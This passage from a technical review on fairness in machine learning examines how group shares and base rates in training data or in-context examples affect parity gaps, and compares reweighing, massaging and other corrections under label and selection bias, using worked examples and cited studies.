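The first step, from half protected to all protected, changes the group share. The second raises the protected group's label rate from 50% to 100%. Neither has a consistent effect across the six tasks. For race on Adult, the second step narrowed the gap by about 1 to 4 points for GPT-4o-mini and four newer models, including GPT-5. For sex on COMPAS, it widened the gap by 11 points. The gaps are absolute values, so a wider one could mean that the model had come to favour the protected group.

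None of the three conditions controls the base rate difference. One condition has eight protected people and eight favourable labels among its 16 examples, but those labels could all belong to one group. The other two conditions each include only one group, so they have no difference to measure.

Li and colleagues also show that the test data strongly affect the parity gap. On Adult by sex, the average gap was 7.4 points on test sets with equal numbers for every combination of sex and label, and 16.2 points on test sets with the natural mix. The equalized-odds formula predicts an increase close to the observed 8.8 points. The models' average recall on the natural test sets implies a TPR − FPR of about 0.47, and multiplying this by Adult's base rate difference of about 20 points gives 9.4 points.

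Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu (2026), in *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?*, compared random examples with examples balanced across every combination of group and label. They used three small language models and a balanced test set from Adult, with race as the attribute. Balancing the examples raised accuracy in all six comparisons but also increased the parity gap in five of them. This is weak evidence against balancing, because accuracy with random examples was between 49% and 57%, and a model that guesses has a parity gap close to zero on any test set. On COMPAS, the models predicted the same label for everyone, which gives perfect parity but makes the predictions useless.

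### Comparing the experiments

The table sorts the main experiments by what they changed in the training data or examples.

| Change | Group shares | Label rates by group | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding another hospital's records | Changed | Not controlled | Accuracy by group |
| Removing a group's records | Changed | About the same | Gap in true positive rates |
| Changing a group's positive labels | The same | Changed | Gap in true positive rates |
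| Setting base rates among 32 examples | Not the target | Changed | Parity gap |
| Equalizing group sizes in tables | Changed | About the same | Parity gap and error rates |
| Choosing glaucoma examples | Changed | Not controlled | Accuracy gap |
| Raising favourable labels within the protected group | The same | Changed in one group | Parity gap |

Ceccon and colleagues tested both label rates and group shares on the same datasets, and their results are the clearest evidence that label rates matter more. Equalizing group sizes had little effect in tabular foundation models, which is consistent with this. The glaucoma correlation suggests the opposite, but it is not robust enough to outweigh these two results.

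The hospital and glaucoma studies measure accuracy, which can improve for both groups while parity gets worse, so their results don't show how training data composition affects parity.

A cleaner test would compare additions like Parts C and D, which differ only in which group has the higher base rate, and measure the signed parity gap on one fixed test set. *DecodingTrust* comes closest, but it uses only 32 examples and three settings. DataSift's experiments don't isolate the effect of the base rate difference. Reweighing avoids one complication because it changes the groups' label rates without adding people.

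## Removing a base rate difference by weighting or relabelling

An engineer who has no better records to add can still change a base rate difference by giving some records more weight than others in training, or by changing some labels. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, describe both methods and call them reweighing and massaging. Either method brings the difference in the training data to zero and keeps the overall label rate the same.

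### How the weights work

Reweighing gives every record a weight that depends only on the person's group s and label y:

weight = P(s) × P(y) / P(s, y)

The numerator is the share of records that would have this combination of group and label if the two were independent, and the denominator is the share that actually has it. In the invented Part C, half the people are protected and 40% of the labels are positive, so under independence 20% of the records would belong to protected people with positive labels. Only 12% do, so each of these records gets a weight of 0.20/0.12 = 1.67.

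| Part C | People | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected, positive label | 60 | 1.67 | 100 |
| Protected, negative label | 190 | 0.79 | 150 |
| Others, positive label | 140 | 0.71 | 100 |
| Others, negative label | 110 | 1.36 | 150 |

Both groups now have a weighted base rate of 100/250, or 40%. Training algorithms usually multiply the loss on each record by its weight, so an error on a protected person's positive label adds about twice as much to the loss as an equally bad error on a protected person's negative label. For algorithms that can't use weights, Kamiran and Calders duplicate some records and drop others until the counts match the weighted totals.

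The weights also multiply the odds of a positive label by the same factor for everyone in a group. This factor is the overall odds divided by the group's odds. In Part C, it is 2.11 for protected people and 0.52 for the others.

### Relabelling

Massaging switches some protected people's labels from negative to positive and the same number of other people's labels from positive to negative. The number of pairs it needs is

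M = |p0 − p1| × n0 × n1 / n

where n0 and n1 are the group sizes and n is their sum. For Part C this gives 0.32 × 250 × 250 / 500 = 40, which is also the number of records times the size of the covariance, 0.08. The four counts end up equal to the weighted totals in the table.

Massaging chooses the 40 pairs using a preliminary model that scores how likely each person is to have a positive label. It then changes the labels of the highest-scoring protected people with negative labels to positive, and those of the lowest-scoring unprotected people with positive labels to negative. Changing these borderline labels should reduce accuracy the least. If biased decisions produced the base rate difference, these people are also plausible victims and beneficiaries of that bias, but the method uses no evidence about whether it affected any particular person.

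### What reaches the predictions

A model trained on data without a base rate difference can still have a parity gap. One example is the unequal-incomes version of Part C, where loan applicants with the same income have the same chance of approval. The relabelled column below assumes that the preliminary model scores people by income alone.

| Loans approved | As recorded | Reweighed | Relabelled |
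|---|---|---|---|
| Protected, higher income | 88% | 94% | 100% |
| Others, higher income | 88% | 79% | 67% |
| Protected, lower income | 8% | 16% | 25% |
| Others, lower income | 8% | 4% | 0% |
| All protected | 24% | 40% | 40% |
| All others | 56% | 40% | 40% |

Both methods equalise the overall rates by creating gaps between people in different groups who have the same income. A model can learn those gaps only if its inputs identify each person's group. After weighting, 85% of higher-income applicants and 11% of lower-income ones have positive labels. With a cutoff of 50%, a model that uses only income would therefore approve the same people as it would without the weights, which is 20% of the protected group and 60% of the others. Relabelling would not change its approvals either.

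Real models use more features and have more people near the cutoff, so they respond more. On Census Income, the same data as Adult, Kamiran and Calders trained a decision tree that gave men positive predictions 16.5 points more often than women. Deleting the sex column left the gap at 16.7 points. A version of the duplicate-and-drop method that picks borderline records cut the gap to 3.3 points and lowered accuracy from 86.1% to 84.3%. That method and massaging generally gave a better combination of accuracy and parity than reweighing, probably because both concentrate on people near the cutoff, while reweighing spreads its effect over everyone.

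### Weighting the whole dataset or each part

Parts A and B each have a base rate difference of 0, but together they have one of −12 points, all of it from the between-part term. An engineer could calculate the weights from the pooled records or separately within each part:

| Base rate difference | Part A | Part B | A and B together |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 0 | 0 | −12 points |
| Pooled weights | +13.8 points | +9.3 points | 0 |
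| Weights within each part | 0 | 0 | −12 points |

The pooled weights are 1.25 and 0.92 for protected people with positive and negative labels, and 0.83 and 1.09 for the others. In Part A, they raise the protected group's positive rate from 40% to 47.5% and lower the others' to 33.7%. Part B changes in the same way. The pooled difference disappears only because these new differences within the parts offset it. Weights calculated separately for each part are all exactly 1, because group and label are already independent within each part.

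Pooled weights and weights within each site can each be wrong, depending on why the base rates differ. If A and B are hospitals and the patients at A really are sicker, a model trained with pooled weights learns that protected patients are more likely to be ill than other patients at the same hospital, which is false. If A and B are loan offices and the bank steered protected applicants to the stricter one, weights within each office do not remove the effect of that steering. The same problem arises in the Berkeley admissions data, where, by calculation, pooled weights for the six departments would widen women's lead in Department 1 from 20 to 31 points.

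Weights within parts are also unstable when the parts are small. If a part has 100 people, of whom ten are protected and 40 have positive labels, independence would give it four protected people with positive labels. If the part has only one such person, that person gets a weight of 4, and a single record has a large influence on the model. If it has none, weighting can't remove the difference.

The choice of attribute to weight by also matters. *Fairness in the prediction of acute postoperative pain using machine learning models* describes models that became less fair by race when the researchers weighted patients by neighbourhood deprivation. Weighting by language introduced a disparity between language groups, and the ratio of their true positive rates went from 0.91, which is close to equal, to 1.35.

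### Simulations with accurate labels

*Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) used synthetic data, in which every label was correct, to find which group is made worse off by removing a real base rate difference. Each dataset had 10,000 people, 70% for training and 30% for testing. A person's chance of the outcome depended on their group and on three other features, which had the same distribution in both groups.

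Ionescu and colleagues trained the same models with and without Kamiran and Calders's weights, repeating the comparison 3,000 times in each of six conditions. The conditions differed in group A's share of the people (20% or 50%) and its prevalence, or base rate (about 7%, 10% or 13.5%). Group B's prevalence was always about 10%.

The weights made almost no difference when prevalence was equal. When it was unequal, they worked well if judged only by the gaps between groups. They roughly halved the parity gap of a logistic regression, from 3.8 to 1.7 points when Group A had the lower prevalence and from 4.1 to 2.1 points when it had the higher. The gap in false negative rates shrank even more, from 15.8 to 2.6 points and from 10.3 to 2.1 points in the same two cases.

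Some of that success came from missing more cases in the group with the higher prevalence:

| Size of the higher-prevalence group | Its prevalence | Other group's prevalence | Change in its positive predictions | Change in its false negative rate | Extra missed cases per 10,000 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13.5% | 10% | −1.5 points | +6.1 points | 82 |
| 50% | 13.5% | 10% | −0.9 points | +3.6 points | 48 |
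| 50% | 10% | 7% | −1.0 points | +5.3 points | 53 |
| 80% | 10% | 7% | −0.4 points | +2.0 points | 20 |

In the first row, the minority's false negative rate rose from 30.7% to 36.8%. This rise accounted for about three quarters of the narrowing between the groups, and improvement in the majority accounted for the rest. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points in every condition. The published rates imply that among 10,000 people, 2,000 of them in the minority, the model would miss about 16 more minority cases and about 17 fewer majority cases.

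The odds factor explains why small groups pay more. Weighting shifts each group's predicted odds from its own prevalence towards the overall prevalence, which is always closer to the larger group's. A higher-prevalence minority's odds fell by about 23%, but a higher-prevalence majority's fell by only 7%. (The first and last rows of the table differ in prevalence as well as size, so 82 against 20 overstates the effect of size. The fair comparisons are 82 against 48 and 53 against 20, and they point the same way.)

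It also explains why the parity gap only halved. Among people with the same other features, the groups' log-odds differed by 0.7. The weights depend on the groups' overall prevalences, whose log-odds differ by only 0.34 when Group A's prevalence is 13.5%. About half of the original difference therefore remained after weighting.

The pattern held for all six types of classifier that Ionescu and colleagues tried. In the minority condition, the false negative rate rose by 3.9 to 6.2 points. A decision tree had almost no gap in false negative rates in that condition before weighting, and a gap of 4.3 points after it.

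Two features of the design limit how well the numbers apply to real clinical models. First, the models could tell the groups apart only through the group column, because nothing else in the data was related to group. Many clinical models now leave out race, so the weights would have to act through correlated features, as in the income example. Second, the models predicted the outcome only when its probability was at least 50%, a high threshold for a condition that affects about one person in ten. A screening programme would probably use a lower threshold, which would change the number of extra missed cases.

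### Real differences and recorded ones

The weighting that harms the minority in these simulations could help it if the labels were wrong. Ionescu and colleagues illustrate this with postpartum depression. If a minority group has a higher rate of depression than other mothers and doctors record it accurately, weighting lowers the group's predicted risk and the model misses more cases. But if members of the group are less likely to get screened or treated, many of their cases go unrecorded. Their recorded base rate can then be lower than that of other mothers, in which case weighting raises their predicted risk and brings it closer to their true risk.

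The choice of label can change whether reweighing raises or lowers a group's predicted risk. *Preparing for the bedside* tested three versions of reweighing on a health system's depression model. The recorded rates of depression probably reflected who received treatment rather than who was ill. *Evaluating Bias-Mitigated Predictive Models of Perinatal Mood and Anxiety Disorders* (Wong, Saini and colleagues, 2024) instead used screening questionnaire results from 19,430 patients as the label. With that label, racial and ethnic minority groups had higher rates of positive screens and lower false negative rates, so the models did not repeat the historical bias against them. Weights based on treatment records could therefore raise a group's predicted risk, while weights based on questionnaires lowered it. Whether the true rates differ by race is still disputed, and questionnaires alone can't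 settle it because they miss anyone who wasn't screened.

The best argument for removing a base rate difference comes from lending. If lenders turned down Black applicants who were as well qualified as the white applicants they accepted, a model that reproduces the old decisions accurately also reproduces the discrimination. Lower accuracy on such labels is not a loss, because nobody should want the model to match them. This argument applies to the unequal-approval version of Part C if the lender had no other good reason for the approval gaps between people on the same income.

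Some laws even forbid using real differences between groups. Kamiran and Calders cite a 2011 ruling by the European Court of Justice that insurers could no longer charge women less than men, although men had more car accidents. They also imagine a bank that can't observe whether an applicant's family would help with repayments after a job loss. If such help were more common in some ethnic groups, using ethnicity as a stand-in would improve the bank's predictions but would still be unlawful discrimination.

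The opposing argument is strongest where a positive prediction brings help. A group with more illness needs more positive predictions, and lowering its rate to the average denies care to people who need it. Breast cancer, for example, is far more common in women than in men, so a model trained to expect it equally often in both would be dangerous.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a loan approval is somebody's decision and an illness is not. The hard cases are labels that are accurate but result from injustice, such as missed repayments in a group that employers have underpaid for years. As with conditional parity, leaving the difference in place perpetuates the disadvantage, but removing it by weighting may lead to loans that some borrowers can't repay. The four counts are the same whichever view is right, so an engineer needs evidence from outside the dataset,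 such as matched applications or independent surveys.

### Selection bias and label bias

If the investigation finds that the groups' true base rates are equal and that something distorted the data, the right remedy depends on the kind of distortion. *How to Be Fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes label bias, where the right people are in the data but some of their labels are wrong, from selection bias, where the labels are right but some people are missing. In both cases, the paper assumes that the chance of a wrong label or a missing record depends only on the person's group and true label.

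They suggest that the Dutch childcare benefits scandal may be a case of selection bias. The tax authority's fraud model relied heavily on tips from the public, who may have reported non-Dutch parents more readily than Dutch ones for the same conduct.

Favier and colleagues show that selection bias multiplies a group's odds of a positive label by a constant, whatever the other features are. Reweighing does the same, so it can undo selection bias exactly if the base rates were equal beforehand and the overall label rate hasn't changed. It can't undo label bias this way. If someone recorded 40% of a group's positive labels as negative, people who were certain to have a positive label now have a 60% chance of one, and multiplying the odds by a constant can't turn 60% back into 100%.

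They also prove that a corrected model can recover the fair distribution perfectly and still have a parity gap on the biased data. Such a model must have a gap if selection made positive labels rarer in one group but not the other, provided the features help predict the label.

Suppose the reweighed column of the income table describes the true population, where both groups have a base rate of 40%, and selection then produced the recorded Part C by leaving out protected people with positive labels and unprotected people with negative labels. A perfect model would give the four kinds of applicants probabilities of 94%, 79%, 16% and 4%. Over the 500 recorded people, these probabilities average 31% for the protected group and 49% for the others, a gap of −18 points. The protected people whom selection left out mostly had higher incomes, so those who remain have a lower average probability than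 the group as a whole. If an engineer adjusted the model until the gap on these records was zero, the model would favour the protected group in the true population.

In *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?*, Maity, Mukherjee and colleagues (2020) reach a similar conclusion for criteria based on error rates. Enforcing such a criterion on a biased sample can make a model worse for the real population, even if the best possible model for that population satisfies the criterion.

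The income example also shows that "fair" can mean two things. In the recorded column, people with the same income have the same chances but the groups have different base rates, while reweighing equalises the base rates and gives people with the same income different chances. Favier and colleagues treat both as possible descriptions of a fair world, and the engineer has to choose one before any correction makes sense.

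### Matching the remedy to the bias

A theorem about exact distributions doesn't guarantee that a method works in practice. When Favier and colleagues added selection bias to synthetic data, reweighing did worse than their theory predicted. They had no firm explanation but suspected that their random forest responded weakly to weights.

Later experiments gave more favourable results for weighting and relabelling. Legast, Calders and Fouss (2025) found in *Influence of Label and Selection Bias on Fairness Interventions* that the type of bias affects how well reweighing, massaging and dropping the sensitive attribute work. Their fuller study, *No evaluation without fair representation* (2026), used student records from Portugal and the Open University, with base rate differences between 0 and about 6 percentage points. They treated the original records as fair, introduced controlled distortions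 into the training data, and tested the models on undistorted records.

Lowering one group's scores before converting them to pass or fail created label bias. Selection bias took two main forms. In "self-selection", mostly low scorers from the disadvantaged group dropped out, as might happen if its weaker members didn't apply. In "malicious selection", someone removed that group's positive records and the other group's negative ones.

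| Method | Label bias | Self-selection | Malicious selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | Mostly helped, but other methods did better | Came close to the undistorted result | Came close to the undistorted result |
| Massaging | Narrowed group gaps, with little benefit to accuracy | Created a large new gap | Overcorrected |
| Dropping the group column | Helped unless the bias affected most of the records | Worked well | Worked well |

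Massaging fails under selection bias because it changes labels that are correct. It does worst under self-selection, where the disadvantaged group looks better than it is because its low scorers are missing, and the version of massaging in these tests could only promote more of its members. Dropping the group column did so well partly because group and label were almost unrelated in the original data. It would probably do worse where other features reveal a person's group, as they do in Census Income.

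Label bias rules out the weights that Kamiran and Calders use, but not all weights. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) derives different ones by assuming that the people who assigned the labels were biased but otherwise tried to be accurate. Other methods look for the labels most likely to be wrong. In *GFLC*, Sulaiman and Roy (2025) do this using a model's confidence, the labels of similar records and an incentive towards parity, so this method too assumes that the base rates should be equal. They also cite earlier experiments in which enforcing parity on faulty labels reduced accuracy for groups whose labels had been sound.

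The two studies' findings on reweighing are compatible because their datasets differ. Legast and colleagues chose datasets in which the groups' base rates were nearly equal, so removing a difference was the right goal, and reweighing repaired the data. Ionescu and colleagues built in a real difference, so removing it was bound to do some harm, and reweighing shifted errors onto a minority.

An engineer could not have learned from ordinary testing which of these had happened. When Legast and colleagues also tested their models on distorted records, the methods ranked differently. For an Open University science course with label bias, two methods that adjust predictions after training came closest to the fair labels but scored poorly on the biased ones. Dropping the group column and massaging both looked good on the biased labels but lost a lot of accuracy on the fair ones. Under selection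 bias, the methods that worked best left the parity gap on the distorted test set almost unchanged, as Favier and colleagues' theorem would suggest.
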